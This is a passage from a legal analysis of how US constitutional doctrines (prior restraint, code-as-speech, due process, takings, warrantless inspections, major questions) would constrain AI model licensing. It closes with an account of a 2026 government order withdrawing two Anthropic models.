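2. Any ban before the court decides must be brief, and must only preserve the existing situation.
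3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Later cases also required clear standards, so that officials could not reject whatever they disliked. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court excused a city from the *Freedman* procedures because its permits for park events did not depend on what the organizers wanted to say.

If releasing an AI model counted as speech, the FRONTIER Act would fit these conditions poorly, because the commerce secretary could suspend a model for weeks before a court reviewed the order. Under *Freedman*, the secretary would have to go to court and prove the case. Anthropic's draft bill comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because a judge decides first. The FRONTIER Act does allow immediate lawsuits on constitutional claims, which would include this objection.

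Requiring a licence to publish scientific papers might be unconstitutional even with good procedures. Brennan pointed out in the Pentagon Papers case that *Freedman* allowed brief restraints because obscenity has no constitutional protection. He saw no similar justification for briefly restraining material that the First Amendment protects.

### When computer code is speech

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to put it online, but he first had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that his *source code*, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech.

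In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, holding that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. The case ended some years later without a final appellate ruling, according to the news outlet SAN. People often cite *Bernstein* for the idea that code is speech, but the appellate opinion that supported it no longer binds any court.

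Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his students, had a similar complaint. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government had changed its rules by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

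*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much the second half of that holding matters. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that removes copy protection from DVDs. Film studios obtained an injunction under a copyright law that prohibits distributing such tools. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the injunction because the law targeted what the program did to a DVD, not any idea it expressed.

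That reasoning let the court apply *intermediate scrutiny*, the easier of two tests for laws that limit speech. Under it, a law must further an important government interest and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face *strict scrutiny*, which few laws pass. The government must then show that its interest is compelling and that the law is narrowly tailored to it.

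Some programs may not be speech. Mark and Scher cite a 2000 case about a company whose futures-trading software issued instructions to buy and sell, which the company advised customers to follow without thinking. The court held that such instructions were not protected speech, so the company had to register with the government before selling the program. An AI model that runs laboratory equipment by itself would be an even clearer example, since no human has to read its instructions.

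### Files that print a gun

In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files that let anyone with a suitable 3D printer make a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down, because foreigners could download them and the company had no export licence. The company removed the files and later sued.

A federal judge refused to suspend the export rules during the lawsuit, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed, 2–1. The majority reasoned that if the company won, it would have lost only some time, whereas nobody could retrieve files that had spread around the world. This reasoning is close to Warren's "disparity of risk". The majority expressly declined to decide whether the export rules violated the First Amendment.

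The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then challenged the settlement, and another federal court blocked it, mainly because officials had not followed the proper administrative procedures. New Jersey also made it a crime to distribute such files. The company challenged that law, and the parties spent years arguing over which court should hear the case.

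Most of the leading technology cases similarly left the main constitutional question undecided:

| Case | Material in dispute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Progressive* | Article on the hydrogen bomb | The government gave up after a newspaper revealed the secret |
| *Bernstein* | Encryption source code | The government loosened its rules before the rehearing |
| *Junger* | Encryption source code | The court protected source code but did not rule on the export rules |
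| *Corley* | Program for copying DVDs | The court upheld the ban |
| *Defense Distributed*, first federal lawsuit | Files for printing guns | The government settled |

This pattern arises partly because lawsuits take years, and by the time they end the secret is often out or the rule has changed. A government that expects to lose also has good reason to give way before an appeals court can set a precedent against it. Without a precedent, officials remain free to try a similar rule on the next technology, and developers cannot be sure whether that rule is lawful.

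### How far judges trust predictions

Restrictions on dangerous technology usually rest on forecasts, which Justice Brennan refused to accept in the Pentagon Papers case. The Supreme Court was much more willing to accept them in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). It unanimously upheld an act of Congress that would ban TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it.

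The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, a concern unrelated to the content of the videos. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the data as the government feared. The Court answered that legislators often have to act on inferences from incomplete evidence, and it gave substantial weight to the government's judgment about national security.

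Mark and Scher think *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) also helps regulators. An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two foreign organizations that the United States had listed as terrorist groups. The Supreme Court let Congress make this a crime without proof that either group was about to attack. The justices reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence. Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous AI model publicly would help terrorists in much the same way.

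The law in *Holder* applied only to people who worked with or for a listed group, and the Court said it was not ruling on independent speech. A developer who posts a model publicly has not coordinated with anyone. The ruling in *TikTok* depended on a foreign government's control over one company, so it would not help officials restrict an American developer.

A court's choice of test could therefore decide an AI case before the court considers the evidence. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic might easily justify a law under *TikTok*, but it would fail Stewart's test unless the judge counted the added risk itself as the damage, as Warren did.

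### Research papers and training code

The First Amendment protects a paper about AI at least as clearly as an article about a bomb. Some people want Congress to extend the born-secret approach to the most sensitive AI research. Mark and Scher treat such a scheme as a classic prior restraint, which would have to pass Stewart's test. They think university research would get full protection, while courts might protect a company's research somewhat less.

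In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no demonstration of destruction by AI that a government could show a judge. Officials now have better evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack killed nobody, so it would support an order about hacking methods better than an order based on a danger to millions of lives.

The government would also have to enforce a secrecy label by asking a court for an injunction or prosecuting whoever published the information, and a trial might reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher note that officials often deal with leaks quietly for this reason.

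Officials have more power over people who have agreed to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former intelligence officer to submit his writing for approval. Government employees and contractors who work on secret AI projects could face similar terms, but a private laboratory that never had access to government secrets has made no such promise.

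The code that engineers write to train a model is probably speech too, because they write it in ordinary programming languages, discuss it with colleagues and learn similar methods in university courses. But after *Corley*, a court might uphold a restriction aimed at what the code does when it runs.

### Model weights

*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. A large model may have trillions of them, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Rules on downloadable models mostly govern weights, so the legal status of weights matters more than that of any other part of a model.

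Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, because no engineer writes them one by one or uses them to explain an idea to a colleague. They compare weights to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) similarly distinguishes source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, from weights, which work mainly as instructions to a machine.

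Unreadability alone can't settle the question, because a ban on vinyl records would restrict music even though nobody can read their grooves. Another article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models deserve the full protection of strict scrutiny because they are models of expressive activity. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, similarly thinks it should matter a lot that the technology is a large *language* model. In June 2026 he called for lawyers to find good test cases.

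The best reply to comparing a model's weights to a record is that somebody chose to give the performance on the record, but nobody has chosen the enormous range of text a model can produce. Whether free-speech law protects the weights therefore depends partly on whether it protects the output. The comparison is also weaker for a model that predicts the effects of mutations than for one that writes essays.

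SAN reported in June 2026 that no court had ruled on whether AI model weights are speech. In March of that year, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the Pentagon had punished it for its views, but she did not need to decide whether the company's models are speech. The lawsuit over the June order that withdrew two Anthropic models made no First Amendment argument.

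In October, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still treated the question as open. It recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections anyway. This would mean giving officials clear criteria and short deadlines, and making them justify a refusal in court. These protections would hinder officials somewhat in an emergency, but a court could strike down a law without them in the first lawsuit, perhaps when the government needed it most.

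### Text that an AI model writes

A model is not a person or an association of people, so Mark and Scher doubt that it has speech rights of its own. They expect courts to protect most of its output as the speech of its human user, much like what someone writes with any other tool.

Several legal scholars disagree in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They conclude that most AI output is not any human's speech, and that a model is a tool for expression, which gets weaker protection than speech itself. For example, if ChatGPT says Paul McCartney was the best Beatle, neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI has necessarily expressed that view.

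But listeners, as well as speakers, have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The recipients had a right to read the material even though its foreign authors had no American speech rights to assert. Someone who wants to read a model's answers could make a similar claim, regardless of who or what counts as their author.

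That claim would be strong if officials banned answers about the president, but much weaker if they banned a working recipe for a pathogen. Courts have long allowed restrictions on speech that forms part of a crime or materially helps foreign terrorists, as scholars note in Lawfare. But courts developed these exceptions for people who help a particular crime or group, and a company that answers questions from millions of strangers may not know when it is doing so.

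### When a safety test is a rule about content

If a law forbade the release of any model that will explain how to make a virus more contagious, an examiner would have to read the model's answers to decide whether they cover the forbidden subject. Mark and Scher warn that a court could therefore treat the law as a rule about content and apply strict scrutiny. A rule requiring every developer to protect its model's weights from theft would face intermediate scrutiny at most, because it applies regardless of what the model writes.

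The scholars in Lawfare would apply intermediate scrutiny to both rules, because both target what a model enables people to do. They compare the safety test to a ban on open fires during a drought, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy. The comparison works better for a model that controls laboratory equipment than for one that only writes, because a fire can spread regardless of its message, while written instructions are dangerous only because someone understands them.

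Under strict scrutiny, the government could easily show that preventing a global epidemic is a compelling interest, but it would have more difficulty showing that the law is narrowly tailored. The law would restrict too much if its test blocked ordinary questions about vaccines. It could also restrict too little by covering only expensive models, which is essentially Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A court might also ask why the law forbids a model to explain information found in any university library.

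The Supreme Court has said that a law does not have to be perfectly tailored. Mark and Scher suggest limiting tests to precisely defined dangers and modelling them on the industry's own safety standards. This would make the law easier to defend, though it would also give companies some influence over how they are tested.

Training a model to avoid one subject may change its answers on others and shift its political slant, and researchers don't fully understand why. A developer could therefore argue that a compulsory test about pathogens had forced it to change what its model writes about politics. The government could reply that the change was accidental, but it would need evidence that developers could pass the test without changing their models' political answers.

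Mark and Scher expect an AI licensing law to contain both content-neutral and content-based rules. Cato suggests content-neutral standards with exceptions for a short list of catastrophic harms. This would prevent most political abuse, but the exceptions would themselves be content-based, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to the part of the law meant to prevent catastrophe.

Rules about the values that developers give their models would be harder to defend. Some companies write documents describing how a model should behave and what values it should have. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) believes regulators could influence a model most through these documents, but warns that rules on their contents raise First Amendment problems.

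### Punishment after publication

A government that can't block a publication in advance may not be able to punish it afterward either. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Instructions that a stranger might use in three years would not qualify as incitement.

Courts have treated detailed instructions differently from advocacy when the publisher meant to help criminals. In the 1990s a hired killer followed parts of a manual called *Hit Man* and murdered three people. The victims' families sued the publisher, which conceded for the sake of argument that it had intended to help murderers. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit. The publisher settled before trial, so this case too ended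 without a final decision on liability.

Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends to use it that way. A researcher who posts the same instructions publicly, out of curiosity or vanity, may not be covered by the law.

Courts are more reluctant to impose liability without intent. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an appeals court refused to make a publisher pay two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on its reference book. The judges held that strict liability for defective products does not apply to the ideas in a book, because publishers might stop printing useful information if they had to guarantee it. They suggested that software might be different if it fails to work as designed.

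Weil's plan for strict liability therefore also depends on what courts count as speech. Victims can sue over a dangerous design if a court treats a model as a product. But if the court treats each of the model's answers as protected speech, victims may have to prove that the company knew of or intended the harm, which they could rarely do after a misuse. A developer could then use the First Amendment against the lawsuit as well as the licence.

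### Compulsory safety disclosures

Laws that require companies to publish safety information force companies to speak but don't stop anyone from speaking. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. Laws governing *commercial speech*, such as advertising, face an intermediate test, which requires them to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The easiest test applies to laws that require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, and most of these laws survive.

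Courts used to apply their most lenient test to most laws requiring businesses to disclose facts. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring certain notices from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. Appeals courts have since blocked compulsory cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about the chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe, so courts could block a compulsory warning about that risk for the same reason.

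The first important AI case concerns a different kind of information. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he applied the intermediate test instead of the easiest one and said that xAI might still win as the case developed. xAI appealed, and the case was still before the Ninth Circuit in June.

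The Ninth Circuit has ruled against two other California disclosure laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny to both, partly because companies had to give opinions on disputed subjects. In the social media case, the judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies.

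The distinction between compelled facts and compelled opinions matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A developer that publishes its existing safety plan is reporting a fact about itself, but one that has to state how likely its model is to help terrorists is giving an opinion, and could argue that the state has forced it to criticize its own product. The laws are therefore safest from a free-speech challenge where they require facts, such as which tests a company ran and what the results were, although a regulator may learn more from the company's judgment of the danger.

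Officials could avoid some of these difficulties by testing models themselves and publishing their own conclusions. But they would need access to the models, and a company might object that the government had searched its premises or taken its trade secrets.

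## Property, searches, fair procedure and the limits of executive power

If officials stop a company before it has done anything wrong, the company can object that it had no hearing, that the government took its property, that inspectors had no right to enter its premises, or that Congress never gave officials the power they used. None of these objections depends on free speech, so they matter most to companies with no free-speech claim, such as the maker of a machine that produces DNA.

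### Seizing first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Due process usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, but the hearing does not always have to come before the deprivation.

In October 1906 Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse. They said the poultry had gone bad, and they planned to destroy it without a hearing, as a city ordinance allowed. The company refused, so the inspectors stopped its whole business. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months. The Court replied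 that somebody would have to guard it, at some expense and perhaps without success, and that legislators could decide whether to require a hearing before food was destroyed.

The owner could still get a hearing afterwards by suing the inspectors, who would have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit. The company's lawyers objected that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence that it was good. That problem is smaller with an AI model, since officials can block its release without deleting it, and experts can test it later.

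The Court also remarked that stopping the whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had not asked for a ruling on that point. Officials worried about one model would have a similarly weak case if they shut down all of a company's products to make it cooperate.

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the Court allowed the government to seize a product without a prior hearing, even though nobody considered the product harmful. Nutrilite was a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley, vitamins and minerals. Its salesmen used a booklet that had once credited it with curing or greatly helping dozens of complaints, including hay fever and deafness. Officials thought that even the revised booklet was misleading, and the government seized shipments 11 times in four months. Justice William Douglas wrote that when only property is at stake,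 a hearing "at some stage" is enough. He compared the seizures to an indictment, which can ruin a man's reputation long before his trial.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented in *Ewing*. The trial court had found that the government brought so many cases to harass the company and damage its business before any of them came to trial. The majority answered that the company could have the cases tried together. That would reduce its legal fees, but it would not bring back lost customers. Critics of AI licensing fear similar pressure, and *Ewing* offers little protection against it.

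Lower courts have applied the rule to other products. In *United States v. Articles of Hazardous Substance*, an appeals court held that officials did not need a judge's prior approval or an immediate hearing afterwards to seize children's sleepwear treated with the flame retardant TRIS.

### What hearing a company can expect

A company must show that it has a legally protected interest at stake before it can demand a hearing. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing, because the contract had promised him only one year.

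A company applying for its first licence may be in the lecturer's position, especially if the law says only the agency "may" approve a model. It has a better claim if the law says the agency "shall" approve any model that passes certain tests. Mark and Scher advise legislators to state when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, and to make licences expire unless the developer renews them, so that nobody acquires a permanent right.

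Officials who revoke a licence usually owe the holder a hearing first. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court struck down a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money. The state did not consider whether the drivers might have been at fault. But eight years later, in *Mackey v. Montrym*, the Court let Massachusetts suspend the licence of a driver who refused a breath test before giving him a hearing, because he could get one immediately afterwards. Judges balance the importance of what the person loses, the risk of a mistake and the public interest in acting quickly.

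Under that approach, courts would probably uphold the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because a company could get a hearing and a decision within weeks. However, the orders fit poorly with the stricter *Freedman* conditions for licensing speech.

A company that wins its hearing may still be left with large losses. In the 1908 decision, the court assumed that the owner could sue the inspectors, but federal law now shields most officials from personal liability for acts on the job, and the government itself generally cannot be sued for damages over discretionary decisions. A company that lost billions during a mistaken suspension would probably recover none of it unless Congress had provided for compensation.

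### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". This protection rarely helps a company whose product the government bans as dangerous. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas when brewing was legal. The state then prohibited alcohol, and the building's value fell from $10,000 to $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a ban on a harmful use of property is not a taking.

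Modern courts consider the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how much it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing. A developer that trains a model after Congress has passed a licensing law can hardly claim that it expected to operate without restrictions. One that spent $1 billion before anyone proposed the law has a better argument, and Mark and Scher warn that the government might have to compensate such a developer. But *Mugler* suggests that even this developer would probably lose if the government refused it a license because of a real danger.

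The government is much more likely to owe money if it takes the property for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it had to pay for raisins that it required growers to hand over under a price-support scheme. An order to surrender a model's weights for military use would look more like the raisin scheme than the Kansas ban.

Regulators also need information that companies would rather keep secret. The chemical company Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, and had to submit the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell them. Congress later let the agency publish much of this material and use it when judging rivals' applications. Monsanto sued, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Whether Monsanto could claim compensation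 depended on what the law had promised when it handed over each batch of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Could publishing it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Made no promise to keep safety data secret | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Guaranteed secrecy for trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto received no adequate payment |
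| After 30 September 1978 | Warned that officials could publish safety data | No |

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the earliest data. The majority had said that a company in a heavily regulated industry should have expected publication, but she pointed out that the industry was just as regulated after 1972, when the majority thought Monsanto could expect secrecy.

Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only claim compensation and could not stop the agency from using the data. A licensing law for AI can avoid most such claims by stating in advance which test results officials may publish. Such claims are harder to avoid if Congress promises secrecy to win companies' cooperation and later withdraws the promise.

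The law limits what a government can demand in return for permission to sell a product. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. In the raisin case, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a decision about hazardous products. The maker of the virus-prediction program would therefore have more trouble resisting disclosure than the maker of an ordinary program. But regulators would have their own reason to keep the program's secrets, since a published description of its safeguards might help someone get around them.

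### Inspectors at the door

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects workplaces as well as homes. In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so the company's president, Bill Barlow, sent him away. The Supreme Court ruled for Barlow, 5–3, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

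The ruling limits inspectors less than it might seem. The Court said that a judge can issue a warrant for a safety inspection without evidence that the company has broken a rule, provided the agency chose the company under a neutral plan, such as one based on the number of workers in each industry. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

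The Supreme Court has let officials inspect *closely regulated* businesses, such as gun dealers, without a warrant, because anyone who enters such a trade knows that the government watches it. The Court applied this exception to mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) and to car dismantlers in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case in which police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles. Under *Burger*, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to serve that interest. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by notifying owners that their businesses are subject to inspection and by limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

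New York's rules on car dismantlers were fairly recent, but the Court treated the trade as a branch of the much older junk business. New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution, in *People v. Scott* (1992).

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance made hotels keep a register of guests, much like Mill's register of poison buyers, and show it to any police officer who asked. Refusal could bring up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the duty to show the register, 5–4, because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, although they need licences. The Court said it had put only four industries in that class: liquor, guns, mines and car junkyards.

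AI companies are unlikely to become the fifth closely regulated industry soon. A court might accept that the most capable models are inherently dangerous, like guns and unlike hotels, but the industry has no long history of close supervision. A new licensing law might supply detailed rules, though after *Patel* legislators should not count on courts to treat the industry as closely regulated. They also have less need for that status, because an AI regulator would mostly want test results, security reports and customer records, which it could demand by subpoena as long as the company could object before it faced a penalty.

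### Warrants for chemical inspections

Congress had to solve this problem for foreign inspectors when it implemented the treaty banning chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, officials first ask the owner of a private plant to consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses, the next step depends on the type of inspection.

For a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant, as in *Barlow's*. It has to show, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the inspectors chose it either on specific evidence or under a neutral plan. A challenge inspection takes place because another country suspects cheating. If the owner refuses it, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

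The inspection that matters most for catching a cheat is therefore the hardest to carry out if the owner objects. The accusing country may have learned of the plant from a spy and may not want an American judge to see the evidence. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. But it lets owners claim compensation from the United States if international inspectors take their property, which gives them less reason to object. If a future treaty let foreign inspectors into American data centres, Congress would face the same choice between protecting the owner and satisfying the accuser.

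A company that objects to an inspection usually delays it by hours or days. An agency could also make reasonable inspections a condition of a licence and refuse the licence to anyone who kept inspectors out.

### Clear words from Congress

Officials can still act after holding a hearing, paying compensation or obtaining a warrant. But if they lack legal authority, a court can cancel their decision, so lack of authority is the best argument for a company refused permission under an old or vague law.

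Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the EPA set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency interpreted this to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the power to restructure the country's energy market.

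Mark and Scher are certain that courts would apply the doctrine to AI licensing, because private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They find that no existing agency has general power over what AI models can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. Aviation and drug regulators can control AI in aircraft and medical devices, but not general-purpose models.

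A president who wanted to act quickly might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies that the military needs. President Biden used it in an executive order on AI in 2023, and nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher think the act might support an order to report large training runs, because it lets the government collect information. But a law meant to increase the supply of scarce goods is a poor basis for keeping a model off the market, especially when anyone with the weights can copy them.

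People can dispute the terms of even a clear statute. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

This affects the FRONTIER Act's power over "imminent catastrophic risk". If the secretary read those words to cover a possible attack five years away, a judge would owe that reading no deference. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by expressly letting the secretary define certain terms, which *Loper Bright* still allows within limits. It could also tell the agency to adjust technical thresholds for specified reasons, since a number of computing operations fixed in law may be out of date in two years.

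### Rules that take longer than models

An agency with clear authority still has to write detailed rules. For an important rule, the White House may take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. These steps could therefore take 240 to 360 days, not counting the time the agency spends drafting the rule and answering comments.

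A separate law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The steps Mark and Scher list for getting approval add up to 268 days, including the final review, and leading developers can release several models in that time. An agency can carry out some of these steps alongside the rulemaking, but it may need new approval each time it changes its questions.

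An agency can act faster by skipping public comment if it has *good cause*, for example in an emergency, or if the rule concerns military or foreign affairs. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a claim of good cause for a rule on pilots who posed a security risk, although the government had issued it more than a year after the attacks of September 2001. But in 2022 a judge struck down a federal mask rule for travellers, partly because health officials had not justified skipping comment. An agency can also save time by deciding individual cases under a broad standard in the statute, without writing a detailed rule first, though companies then have less warning of what it will require.

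Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from public comment, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. This would save time but make the rules somewhat worse, because public comments let outsiders point out mistakes. Courts also strike down rules as *arbitrary and capricious* if an agency ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence, and a rule issued without public comment is more likely to have such flaws. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect immediately and expire after a year unless the agency has considered comments by then.

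When a company shows that a licence refusal was arbitrary, the court seldom grants the licence itself. It normally sends the case back to the agency, which may refuse again for better reasons.

### How a European court reviewed a precautionary ban

Courts in the European Union also ask officials for evidence and reasons, but EU law explicitly accepts precaution as a ground for acting. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers added virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer made, to animal feed to speed growth. Some governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed.

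The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer argued that the Council had banned it without proof of harm and against expert advice. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban.

The court held that officials may not act on a purely hypothetical risk and need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. But they do not have to wait until science has proved the danger or until people fall ill. The Council could reject its committee's conclusion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. The Council had relied in part on passages from the committee's report and on a new experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in live rats.

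EU law also requires *proportionality*, which means a measure must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. Pfizer proposed waiting for more research. The judges asked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate, and they accepted that protecting public health can justify serious losses for a company. Pfizer had failed to get the ban suspended during the case, so its product was off the European market for more than three years before the company lost.

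European judges sometimes annul such measures. Later in 2002 the same court overturned the European Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs. It held that the Commission had no power to withdraw them, and added that no new evidence about the drugs had appeared since officials last approved them.

The Commission could probably rely on *Pfizer* if it ordered a developer to withdraw an AI model under the EU AI Act. Tests showing that the virus-prediction program could design a more contagious strain would make the danger much more than speculation, even if nobody could estimate the chance of an attack. An American judge applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test might well accept the same evidence. The main difference is that the European developer could not invoke any rules as demanding as the American ones on prior restraint.

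### What a careful statute can settle

Congress can remove the obstacles its own statutes create. It can name an agency, state plainly that the agency may stop a model before release, and exempt urgent rules from the slowest procedures. A company refused permission under such a law would lose its best argument, which is that Congress never gave the agency this power.

Congress cannot repeal the constitutional requirements, but it can prepare for them by offering a hearing within days of an emergency order, warning companies which information officials may publish, and having inspectors apply for warrants under a neutral plan. These steps would not seriously weaken a licensing system. Compensation might be expensive if Congress broke an earlier promise, but even then the government could usually act before paying.

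Officials would still need evidence that satisfies a judge, however carefully Congress wrote the law. A challenge inspection based on secret foreign intelligence, for example, could fail for lack of a warrant. Officials would also still face the free-speech limits if a court treated the model or its output as speech.

Mistaken orders would also still harm companies. Due process lets officials stop a harmless product for weeks before holding a hearing. A start-up with one product and two months' cash may go bankrupt before it wins its case. Congress could require the government to pay for the losses when an order proves unjustified, but officials worried about the cost might then hesitate to act against a real danger.

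## What happened when the US government withdrew two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without first giving it a hearing. Congress had never said when officials may take an AI model off the market. The order lasted 18 days. It is the closest thing so far to a test of prior control on a frontier model, although the reported danger was hacking rather than a global catastrophe.

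### The White House objects to a wider release

In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose skill at exploiting software flaws worried officials. The company shared it only with selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software. It then planned to add about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120.

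An unnamed official confirmed on 29 April that the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. The reports mention no legal order. But Anthropic had only recently begun to repair its relations with the administration, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), so it still had good reason to listen.

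### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order required the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners, so the White House would have a regular say in the kind of decision it had objected to in April.

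The order also states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot treat the section as a source of licensing power, but they keep the powers they already had under other laws, including export control.

### The letter of 12 June

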